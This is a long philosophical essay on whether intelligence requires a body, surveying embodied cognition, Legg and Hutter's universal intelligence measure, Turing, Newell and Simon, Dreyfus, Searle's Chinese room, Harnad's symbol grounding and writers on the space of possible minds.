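# Does Intelligence Need a Body? Embodiment and the Space of Possible Minds

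## What is meant by a body, an interface and a possible mind

A system is embodied if it senses and acts through a body whose own properties affect what the system does. Every animal that anyone calls intelligent is embodied in this sense. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers treat the body as part of thinking, or at least as necessary for it. Their research programme is called embodied cognition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, its members share little beyond the conviction that computational theories of the mind have neglected the body. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, group it with the related ideas that cognition is embedded, enacted and extended. Opponents reply that minds with bodies may be a tiny and unrepresentative sample of possible minds. The dispute became more pressing once engineers could train capable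 language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, without giving them a body.

### Which machines have bodies

Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer of the 1990s, received its opponent's moves and returned its own. A language model with network access reads web pages and sends commands that can write files, order goods or operate equipment on another continent. A walking robot turns motor commands into steps, and whether a step succeeds depends on the robot's leg length, trunk weight and joint friction.

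Each of these machines has an interface, meaning the channels through which a system receives inputs and sends outputs. A body is an interface whose own shape, mass and wear affect what the system does. Only the robot has one. Deep Blue's hardware had weight and gave off heat, but neither was supposed to affect the move it chose. The language model can reach much further into the world than the robot can, but reach does not determine whether a system has a body. Deep Blue and the language model are bodiless systems, meaning they have an interface but no body.

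A body need not be made of matter. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph, counts simulated agents as embodied and gives the example of Habitat, a 2019 platform on which researchers train virtual agents in three-dimensional environments. Such an agent senses and acts in a simulated world through a virtual body. If its simulated camera sits low, it cannot see over a simulated table. The monograph also describes a harder case, a system that interacts with the world through detectors, communication links and signal controllers spread across an installation. Nothing there looks like a body, but the layout of the equipment affects what the system can sense and do.

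*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which any visual, virtual or physical form counts as a body, so a chatbot with an avatar is embodied. That definition suits product designers, who care whether users trust the product. But an avatar that doesn't change what the system senses or does only depicts a body, so experiments with it can't show whether intelligence needs one.

Embodiment requires more than running on a machine, which every program does. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as one large computation and the agent as a smaller computation that the large one carries out step by step. An agent in this position is "embedded". (Philosophers of mind use the word differently, for the habit of relying on outside props such as pen and paper.) If embedding were enough for embodiment, even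 a spreadsheet would have a body, and there would be no debate about whether intelligence needs one. Engineers also work hard to prevent a chip's physical character from affecting its results. Gordon Pask, a cyberneticist whom Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) quote in *Glamour muscles*, observed that an electrical valve that also responds to temperature or vibration is to that extent a bad valve.

Embodiment may come in degrees. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent embodied to the extent that its sensors, actuators and policy (the rule by which it picks actions) are part of the environment's state. An ordinary simulated agent is slightly embodied, because the environment changes its policy through rewards but does not change its sensors or the set of actions it can take. Living organisms are at the far end of the scale, because the physical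 world can rearrange any part of them.

### Why legs are not enough

Beaulieu and Kriegman dispute the usual reason for putting an AI system into a robot, which is that a robot that moves can choose what it will see next and so learn what its actions cause. They accept that it can, but argue that this only makes learning more efficient. A program that stays in one place could infer the same causes and effects from a large enough record of the relevant observations, though assembling that record might take a lot of work. The robot's freedom is also more limited than it seems, because its designers decided beforehand which quantities it can sense and which movements it can make. A robot with light sensors, for example, will not turn them into smoke detectors. The same objection applies to machines that rearrange their own parts, because engineers also decided what can be rearranged.

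Organisms grow and repair their own sensors and limbs, and they die if they fail, whereas a phone with a flat battery works again once someone charges it. Beaulieu and Kriegman reserve the word "embodiment" for this continual making and defending of a body. They call ordinary robots "glamour muscles" because such robots copy the outward form of living things but leave the upkeep to people. On their account, a program that cannot move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. Their best example of a machine approaching this kind of embodiment comes from work Pask published around 1960. He grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy to those whose output showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits came to respond to vibration, although nobody had designed a part to do so.

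The critical half of this argument seems right. Putting an image classifier on legs changes the data it gets and the jobs it can do, and there is no obvious reason to expect more than that. The constructive half has a drawback. If only self-maintaining things are embodied, hardly any robot yet built counts, and we can't use the record of robotics as evidence on whether bodies matter. We can use it under the weaker definition, on which a body need only affect what the system does. One of their illustrations is also dated. They wrote in 2023 that no existing language model would commit itself to anything other than language without expert modification, but an agent that writes its own tools, like the one Ma and Narayanan (2026) imagine in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, could at least connect itself to new kinds of data.

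Interaction asks for much less than a body. Deep Blue interacted with its opponents, and a thermostat interacts with a room.

Grounding is a separate idea. It is a connection between a system's symbols and what they stand for that does not run only through other symbols. A dictionary has no grounding because it explains words only with other words. A program that prints "hot" whenever a thermometer passes 40 degrees has a little grounding, though it has no body. A clockwork toy that walks across a table has a body of sorts but no symbols to ground. So the symbol grounding problem, which is how a program's symbols could mean anything to the program itself, does not settle by definition whether the program needs a body.

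### Three claims about what a body does for intelligence

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, list embodiment among the essential ingredients of humanity's most distinctive achievements and name its absence as a current limitation of chatbots. Their claim could be read in several ways, and different evidence would count against each reading.

The strongest reading of embodiment is the constitutive claim that bodily processes are part of what intelligence is, so nothing without a body could be intelligent. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) presents a current version, in which physical limits, metabolic energy use and the coupling of sensing to movement are part of intelligence itself, and acknowledges that this idea is more contested than symbol grounding. One clear case of an intelligent system without a body would refute the claim, but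 a defender can always answer that the system is not really intelligent. Unless the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as intelligence, no experiment will change either side's mind. Wheeler (2014), in *Revolution, Reform, or Business as Usual?*, asks for roughly this kind of agreement, a "mark of the cognitive" that identifies the parts of a thinking system without referring to where they are.

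Defenders of embodiment also need to show more than that thought changes when the body changes. Wheeler gives the example of a mathematician who cannot finish a calculation without pen and paper. Her thinking depends causally on the pen, but the pen could be part of her thinking or only a tool for it, and the same is true of her hand. Wheeler draws a more general reason for doubt from functionalism, the standard philosophy of mind in cognitive science. Functionalism identifies a mental process by its causes and effects, so different materials could carry out the same process, and no particular body would be essential to it.

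Wheeler argues that a material can matter a great deal to the speed and timing of a process without being irreplaceable. He discusses an apparent counterexample, a controller that Dale and Husbands described in 2010, in which two chemicals react and diffuse around a ring of cells. The controller steered a wheeled robot with whiskers so that the robot tracked a falling circle, told the circle from a diamond, and switched to avoiding circles after a particular signal. The experiment rather supports Wheeler, since the chemicals were simulated.

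The more modest developmental claim is that a system must have a body to acquire intelligence, though perhaps not to keep it. An adult who becomes paralysed and goes on thinking is no evidence against this claim, and is only weak evidence against the constitutive claim, because a paralysed person still has a living body. A system that became intelligent without ever having a body would refute both claims, because under the constitutive claim intelligence requires a body at all times, including when it is first acquired. Language models are the obvious candidates, but they learned from text written by people with bodies.

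The practical claim is that a body makes intelligence easier to achieve, or achievable with fewer resources, without being necessary. An intelligent system without a body would not refute this claim. Evidence against it would have to come from a fair comparison in which systems with and without bodies had the same limits on data and computing, and the bodiless ones did as well. Both kinds of system would have to be able to attempt the tasks, which rules out walking. Beaulieu and Kriegman's remark about efficiency does not refute the practical claim, at least where a moving machine gathers its data more efficiently than people could gather it for the machine.

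### A definition of intelligence with no body in it

All these tests depend on some definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then formalizes that definition mathematically.

Agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Two coins go up, the player calls the number of heads, and the player keeps both coins if the call is right. The action is 0, 1 or 2, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to call 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. An agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are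 biased and change its call. The agent's score over all environments is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m), summed over every environment m in E.

In the formula, the agent π is purely a rule that gives the probability of each next action based on the history so far. An environment m is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, m) is the total reward the agent can expect in m. The resulting sum, Υ (capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

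K(m) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment m, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies m on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no short program produces it. The factor 2^(−K(m)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable because equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. By this principle, the intelligent way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is with 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits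 the same numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue scores low on this scale. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has little weight because it takes many bits to specify, and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. A crude learner that only tabulates which actions brought reward after which observations scores higher.

The formula requires an agent to have an interface, but not a body. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) specifies that the agent must be able to generate output and receive input that includes a reward. Without this interface, V is undefined. One odd result is that the walking robot's legs belong to its environment, because π is the controller and the legs are on the other side of the channel. People may not score especially well on this measure. Legg and Hutter point out that the human brain is rather specialised, since much of it serves the human sense organs,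 and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might come close to a person's score.

Defenders of the constitutive claim think the body is part of the mind, so they will object to a line between agent and environment that separates the controller from the legs. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) identifies the clean separation of agent from environment as a strong assumption of Legg and Hutter's definition. Legg and Hutter show that one can define intelligence coherently without mentioning a body, but they do not show that the constitutive claim is false, because their framework excludes it from the start.

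The definition has several problems. K is not computable, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of reference machine, even though switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) reports his own earlier proof that, for any environment, some reference machine makes every agent's score arbitrarily close to its value in that environment alone. A suitable machine could therefore make universal intelligence almost entirely a measure of skill at chess, or at walking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula.

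Intelligence in this sense is success at goals, understanding is grasping what one's symbols are about, and consciousness is having experiences. The three need to be kept separate because an argument that one of them requires a body may not apply to the others. For example, a critic can accept that a machine succeeds at everything Legg and Hutter measure and still deny that it understands or feels anything.

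### Possible minds

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist, including those that evolved, those that were built, and those that will never exist. It differs from the set of agents that Legg and Hutter's formula can score. The formula can score a rule that picks its actions at random, which few people would call a mind, but it can't score some candidate minds. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) considers "pure thinkers", beings that think without having any senses. The formula gives them no score because they receive no reward signal.

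The counting argument is that embodied minds are a vanishingly small part of the space of possible minds, so minds in general do not require embodiment. "Vanishingly small" only has meaning given a measure, a rule that assigns sizes or weights to sets. The weights 2^(−K(m)) do not provide a measure over minds because they apply to environments.

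## 1950 to 1990: whether a program without a body can understand

The argument over whether intelligence needs a body is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of general-purpose computing in the 1930s, compared machines with and without bodies in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report that was not published for about twenty years. He returned to the subject in 1950, in the paper that made the question of thinking machines famous.

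### Turing's two routes

Turing's more ambitious idea in 1948 was to replace every part of a man with machinery. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels, and a computer too big for it to carry would control it from a distance. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where it would endanger people, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

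Turing proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do more or less without a body. He listed games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later built robots meant to be intelligent through their bodies, sees this passage as the point where AI took its direction. He writes in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of the field's work in its first decade. Turing thought that learning languages would be the most impressive item on the list because it was the most human, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. His reasons for setting the body aside were therefore practical, and on language he came close to the developmental claim.

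Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which. Both may boast of their strength, but the interrogator can't ask for a physical demonstration. Turing liked the game because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise it for doing badly in beauty competitions, any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

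The rules of the game rest on the unargued assumption that intellect can be separated from body. Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thought that the machine would lose. He accepted this limitation as long as a machine could not easily pass without thinking. Such a test can detect minds that converse like ours, but it can't show how many other kinds there might be.

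At the end of the paper, Turing again described two ways to begin. Engineers could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as people teach a child, by pointing things out and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

Turing proposed starting with a "child machine", a fairly simple program that would learn from rewards, punishments and instructions. It would have no legs and might have no eyes, so it could obey only rather intellectual orders, such as doing its homework. Turing did not think this mattered much, and he cited Helen Keller as proof that education needs only two-way communication between teacher and pupil. Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her hand. Her case shows that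 a pupil can learn without sight or hearing. But Keller learned through touch, and by her own account she grasped what words were when Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other. Turing's conclusion may still be right, but Keller's case is weak evidence for it because she could touch, taste and walk.

Turing also had a quantitative reason to think a machine could do without a body. Estimates at the time put the brain's storage at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, and guessed that the brain used only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking and most of the rest for keeping visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, "at any rate against a blind man", which is about half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. If he was right about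 the proportions, giving a machine sight would multiply the cost of building it, and the practical claim would be wrong about which kind of machine is cheaper to build.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Most researchers took the abstract route. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the most prominent, explained in their 1975 Turing Award lecture why they thought it would work. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into larger structures, called expressions. Its processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Some expressions stand for those processes, so the machine can carry out its own instructions. Any general-purpose computer comes close to this description.

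Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that a system of this kind "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" here means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that one could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. The system must match the scope of human intelligence, which means behaving in ways that suit its ends and meet the demands of its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

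The word "physical" means only that symbol systems obey the laws of physics and that engineers can build them. It does not imply a body. If the sufficiency half of the hypothesis is true, a big enough computer in a cupboard needs only the right organisation to be intelligent. If the necessity half is true as well, people are intelligent because of the symbol processing in them, and their eyes and hands only supply it with data and carry out its decisions. The constitutive claim would then be false, but the practical claim could still be true, since a body might be an easy way to get a symbol system well organised.

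The definition includes the outside world through the idea of designation. For Newell and Simon, an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A robot's expression for a cup designates the cup if it lets the robot pick the cup up or steer round it. Expressions can also designate other expressions or processes inside the machine, which requires no sensors, so everything a theorem-proving program refers to can be inside the computer. But a program that answers questions about restaurants neither affects nor responds to any restaurant, so by Newell and Simon's definition it is unclear what its word "restaurant" designates.

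They openly traced this emphasis to logicians, who in their account first made progress "by walking away from all that seemed relevant to meaning". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart trace the same tradition back to Hobbes, who held that reason was nothing but reckoning, and to Leibniz, who wanted to assign every object a characteristic number.

Newell and Simon presented their hypothesis as an empirical one, and compared it with the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease. But their hypothesis is easier to refute than germ theory. Germ theory is still true even though many diseases have other causes, while a single intelligent creature that worked without a symbol system would disprove the claim that such systems are necessary for intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus thought that all humans worked in some other way.

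### Dreyfus on skill

Simon had predicted that engineers would automate a flexible central nervous system long before comparably flexible senses and limbs. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) asked what would follow if the nervous system's work depended on the limbs. His argument draws on phenomenology, a school of philosophy that describes experience as people live it, and especially on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

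Dreyfus begins with perception. He argues that people do not recognise a thing by checking off its features, because what they take the thing to be affects how its features look. A hazy film on an apple looks like moisture to someone who believes the apple is fresh and like dust to someone who believes it is wax. Listeners hear the same sound as different consonants or vowels depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. Dreyfus quotes the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger on the speech-recognition machines of the time. They measured several features of a sound, treated the measurements as coordinates, and divided the resulting space into blocks, one for each sound. This worked for twenty to a hundred sounds, but with more than that the blocks became too small and crowded for the machines to tell apart.

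Dreyfus argued that perception is guided by a vague expectation that still narrows the possibilities. Someone who expects a drink of water and gets milk tastes neither for a moment, then usually recognizes milk, rather than guessing gasoline, because they are at a meal. A computer, he argued, could imitate this only by testing a series of definite hypotheses against definite data. He thought people instead have a partly indeterminate sense of the whole, which determines what the details are and is in turn corrected by them.

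He then located this expectation in the body. A person learning to drive or dance follows rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over. Dreyfus thought the rules had not merely become unconscious, since the new performance is more flexible than the rules were. He saw perception as the same sort of skill. To feel silk as silk, a person has to move a hand in a certain way, or be ready to. The skill also carries over from one organ to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance without comparing a list of visual features with a list of tactile ones. Dreyfus concluded that pattern recognition is a bodily skill on which all intelligent behaviour rests, so whether AI is possible depends on whether there can be an artificial embodied agent.

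Dreyfus thought a digital computer would fail even if it had wheels and arms. He objected to running any body by explicit rules on definite data. To pick up a block, the computer that Marvin Minsky's group at MIT was using had to calculate the positions of the block and the arm in geometrical space. People have a different sense of space. The places where a person scratches their ear and their back may be close together, but the person does not reach the back by continuing the movement that reached the ear. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like ours.

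To show that skills need no such rules, Dreyfus described how a person might acquire one. The person waves a hand at random, it touches something, this satisfies a need, and the person repeats the movement. The only principle involved is "Do that again". This is a good account of how a creature could learn to reach without knowing any geometry, but it hardly sets people apart from computers. Turing had already described a machine in which a reward signal makes the events that preceded it more likely to recur, and had reported some experiments with one. If skills develop as Dreyfus suggested, a program can in principle acquire them too, provided that it controls a hand or something else it can move.

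### Dreyfus on relevance

The other half of the case is that nobody can sort facts into relevant and irrelevant ones in advance, because almost any fact could bear on some human purpose. The weight of the pieces is irrelevant in a game of chess, for example, but it may matter a good deal to someone who manufactures chess sets.

Dreyfus illustrated this with a bet on a horse race, an example that the philosopher Charles Taylor had elaborated. A computer could bet fairly well, perhaps better than the average gambler, using the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But the result may also depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey's mother died the day before. The programmer could store the fact that people often perform badly after a bereavement, but could not tag it "horse racing", because it bears on indefinitely many other things.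 Retrieving everything connected with the key words would not help either, because "jockey", "man" and "horse" would bring up the facts about centaurs. If the computer tests each fact for its effect on the race, it will never finish, and if it leaves some facts out to save time, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the result.

Dreyfus and Taylor argue that human gamblers escape this dilemma because they never face a set of neutral facts. A person who wants to pick the winner already sees the race as an effort that could fail, so dangers to that effort stand out. A gambler who reads in the obituary column that the jockey's mother has died sees at once that it matters, and may bet against the form.

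The body matters less to this argument than to the argument from skill. A purpose, together with a general grasp of what it is to strive and fail, determines which facts are relevant. Dreyfus thought such purposes come from human needs and bodily capacities, which is plausible for people, but he did not show that nothing else could supply them.

### The replies to Dreyfus

The fiercest reply to Dreyfus came before his book, in response to papers he had published in 1965 and 1967 that already contained much of the book's argument. Dreyfus had suggested that a computer could not calculate fast enough to move a mechanical arm in a game of ping-pong. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that engineers routinely settle such questions for any given arm, and that the reflections of phenomenologists "simply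 cannot be relevant".

Papert had two better points. The first was that how thinking feels is a poor guide to how it works. A clear blue sky does not look like a mosaic, although the retina that registers it is made of separate cells. Similarly, a chess player may have a vague sense of the whole board, but an engineer can't learn from that what a chess program has to do. The second was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could succeed. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. He also drew conclusions about all possible computers from the small machines of the 1950s and 1960s, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. Papert also mentioned that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

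The philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books and questioned how much its ageing examples of failure could prove. In a published letter, Dreyfus admitted that a catalogue of failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, but he held that optimists had to show how a computer could either ignore the human context of a problem or be programmed with it. This was a reasonable demand of people who were promising results, but failing to meet it in 1973 would not prove that nobody ever could.

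Later technology has supported only half of Dreyfus's position. He wrote that no one knew how to begin to build a machine that could take dictation, and he thought that only embodied beings were capable of this kind of recognition. Ordinary phones now take dictation, using digital processors. A current language model that reads about the jockey's bereavement can also point out that he may ride badly, without testing every fact it has absorbed. These systems count heavily against the claim that such abilities require a body. But Dreyfus was right about the weakness of supplying a program with a list of features or a set of tagged facts. These systems instead learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers.

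His later position was also narrower than his reputation suggests. *Mind Over Machine*, a 1986 book he wrote with his brother, argues that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours, but it does not treat AI as impossible in principle. The argument covers only human-like intelligence. A bat-like intelligence would presumably need a body more or less like a bat's, but neither claim implies that every intelligence needs a body.

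### The Chinese room and the robot reply

Dreyfus argued that computers would fail at certain tasks. The American philosopher John Searle granted, for the sake of argument, that they would succeed, and asked whether they would then understand anything. His target in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a type of program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although that detail is not in the story.

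Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. Using the rules, he identifies the characters that come in purely by shape and chooses which characters to pass out in response. He doesn't know that the people outside regard the characters they send in as stories and questions, and the ones he returns as answers. The rulebook is so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

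The obvious reply for anyone who thinks understanding requires a body is that the room has no contact with hamburgers. Searle called this the robot reply and attributed it to people at Yale. According to this reply, the computer would really understand if engineers put it inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could perceive, walk about, hammer nails and eat.

Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding is more than manipulating symbols, because they have added causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined his room inside the robot's head. Without his knowing it, some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out make the motors move the robot's legs. He still only matches shapes, and he understands no more Chinese than before.

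How far Searle's answer succeeds depends on how a body is supposed to supply meaning. If cameras are supposed to help by sending the program extra information, his answer seems right. That information reaches the man in the room as more characters he can't read, and having more of them won't teach him what any of them means.

A defender of embodiment can instead attribute the understanding to the whole robot, including its camera and legs. On this view the man inside need not know Chinese, just as no single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain needs to. When critics had said that the room as a whole might understand, Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand. In 1989 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that Searle can't memorise a camera in the same way. To take over everything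 that the robot does, he would have to do the seeing himself, and he would then see the hamburger when the character for it arrived. Searle's method of showing that a program does not understand therefore fails for a system that includes sensors, though this does not prove that a robot would understand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly argued, in a comment printed with Searle's paper, that Searle had shown only that a causal link running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link.

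Searle's argument also fails to refute the view that Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty, but for a different reason. Searle's robot has a program in one place and a body in another, with symbols passing between them. Dreyfus rejected this picture of a person. He thought that skilled action doesn't consist in running a program, so an argument about what programs lack doesn't apply to his view.

Searle, however, attributed understanding to the biology of the brain, not to having a body. He thought a machine could understand only if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. In *Intentionality* (1983) he wrote that each of us is in effect a brain in a vat, with the skull as the vat. On that view, a brain in a tank could understand a great deal if it received suitable stimulation, and a robot could run a program and move around the world without understanding anything.

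### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion about programs that only manipulate symbols, and tried to identify what they lacked. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) starts from the observation that the meanings of a computer's symbols seem to depend on the people who read the output.

His illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Suppose you have to learn Chinese as a second language and this dictionary is your only source. You look up a character and find a string of other characters, you look those up and find more, and you never arrive at what any of them means. The task may not be quite hopeless, since cryptographers have deciphered ancient scripts from the texts alone. But they already knew another language and a good deal about the world that people write about. In Harnad's harder version you have to learn Chinese from the dictionary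 as your first language. He thought that a pure symbol system was in this position. (Thirty years later the octopus thought experiment raised much the same worry about language models.)

Harnad proposed grounding some of the symbols in two kinds of non-symbolic representation. The first, an iconic representation, is an internal copy of the pattern that an object such as a horse produces on the retina, and it preserves the pattern's shape. A creature can compare icons to tell whether two things look the same, or how alike they are. Icons are not enough for naming, because horses look different from every angle and their icons blend into those of donkeys and cows. To name a horse, the creature needs the second kind, a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the other things it has had to tell them apart from. Some detectors for these features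 may be innate. The creature learns others by sorting things and finding out when it has sorted them wrongly, and Harnad suggested that neural networks could do this learning.

The name "horse" is then attached to the horse detector's output, which grounds the name. Once a system has enough grounded names, it can combine them into descriptions and learn new words from language alone, for instance from a dictionary. In Harnad's example, someone who can pick out horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight.

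Harnad's scheme is more plausible for "zebra" than for "justice" or "although", which have no detectors of their own and are hard to define in terms of things detectors can pick out. The scheme also has difficulty accounting for error, an objection Fodor had already raised against causal theories of meaning in *Psychosemantics* (1987). A detector that responds to horses will also respond to some cows on dark nights. The second response seems to be a mistake, but if a symbol means whatever triggers it, "horse" means "horse or cow on a dark night" and the detector never errs. Harnad's appeal to feedback helps, because the consequences of treating a cow as a horse can show the system that it has gone wrong. But this requires that the difference matter, at least to whoever provides the feedback.

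### Which arguments need a body

Peter Wolfendale, a philosopher who thinks artificial minds are possible with or without flesh, distinguishes incarnation, interaction and immersion in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* (2021), which helps sort these arguments. Incarnation means that something physical carries out the thinking. Interaction means that the thinker and an environment affect each other, as when an animal moves its eyes and sees something new. Immersion means that thinking rests on an immediate practical grasp of the environment, like that of a driver who can feel the width of the car.

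Newell and Simon require a mind to be physically built, but accept any material that can store and process symbols. Searle accepts only a material with the causal powers of a brain. Neither requirement involves limbs. Turing's child machine also needs a way to communicate with a teacher, but that interface need not be a body.

Harnad's argument requires only a little interaction. A fixed camera connected to a network that learns to name the animals in front of it, with a person correcting its mistakes, has sensors and feedback and meets every condition in the 1990 proposal. Harnad set a higher standard for crediting a machine with a mind. In his "Total Turing Test", a machine must match people at dealing with objects as well as at conversation, so it would need a robot body to pass. But that test is a standard of evidence for having a mind like ours, and it demands much more than is needed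 to give a symbol some grounding.

Of these writers, then, only Dreyfus makes an argument that calls for a body, because only he requires immersion. Wolfendale sees a gap even in that argument. He distinguishes conditions that enable thought from constraints that limit what thought can be, and he warns against reading features of the human mind into every possible mind. Geometry may have begun with reaching and pointing, yet mathematicians have proved that one can turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, which no hand can do and which at first nobody could picture. Bernard Morin, one of the mathematicians who worked out how to do it, was blind. If human thought can move that far from its bodily origins, the way people acquired it is uncertain evidence about how other minds would have to acquire it.

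## 1984 to 2025: the claim that embodied minds are a tiny part of all possible minds

AI researchers have long warned, as Wolfendale does, against reading human features into every possible mind. In 1984 Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who works on AI, published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, which called for several disciplines to work together to describe the whole range of minds. Other writers later argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of this space. The claim that embodied minds also occupy a tiny part is a different one, and the writers who come closest to making it were mostly counting something other than embodied minds.

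### A map without sizes

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) summarises Sloman's proposal. Sloman thought that what he called "behaving systems" clearly included more than one sort of mind, and that the space of these systems had many discontinuities. He rejected both a single line between things with minds and things without, and a smooth scale on which small enough steps would lead from a thermostat to a person. Software makes the discontinuities plausible, since one added instruction can give a program an ability it previously lacked altogether, such as repeating a step until something changes.

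Sloman wanted researchers to study similarities and differences between systems instead of sorting everything into minds and non-minds. They would survey what different minds can do and explain the results by examining virtual machines, which exist only as running software, such as a chess player on a computer that also does accounting. This work might show how minds without bodies differ from minds with them. It would not show which kind takes up more of the space of possible minds, because it would describe differences without measuring how much of the space each kind occupies.

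Sloman also criticised theories of embodied cognition without counting possible minds. Sloman (2011), in *Comments on “The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush”*, a reply to an interview with a fellow philosopher, discusses a pair of meshed gear wheels. A toddler who plays with them may discover that they always turn in opposite directions. An older person can work out that they must, because the wheels are rigid, the cogs can't pass through each other, and at least one pair of cogs is always in contact. The older person may still look at real gears, but only as a diagram to help keep track of the reasoning, so it wouldn't matter if those gears were actually soft.

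Sloman thinks that many theorists of embodied cognition overlook this kind of reasoning, and that their theories may be a good approximation to the cognition of insects and microbes. His gear example is good evidence against the view that all cognition is sensing and moving. It does not refute the developmental claim, because the person who reasons about the gears handled things as a toddler.

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, later took up Sloman's phrase. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) uses it for every mind that could exist, on Earth or elsewhere. He allows that an agent may lack a body, as long as it has an interface with some environment. He asks how consciousness is distributed through this space, but not what fraction of the minds in it have bodies.

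### How small the human part is

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, described a map of possible minds in his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences. The map is a sphere in which all humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which might be much cleverer than ours but would still be people in our sense of the word. A larger region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds minds stranger still. The sphere lies within a larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection, a process that designs complicated things without being a mind.

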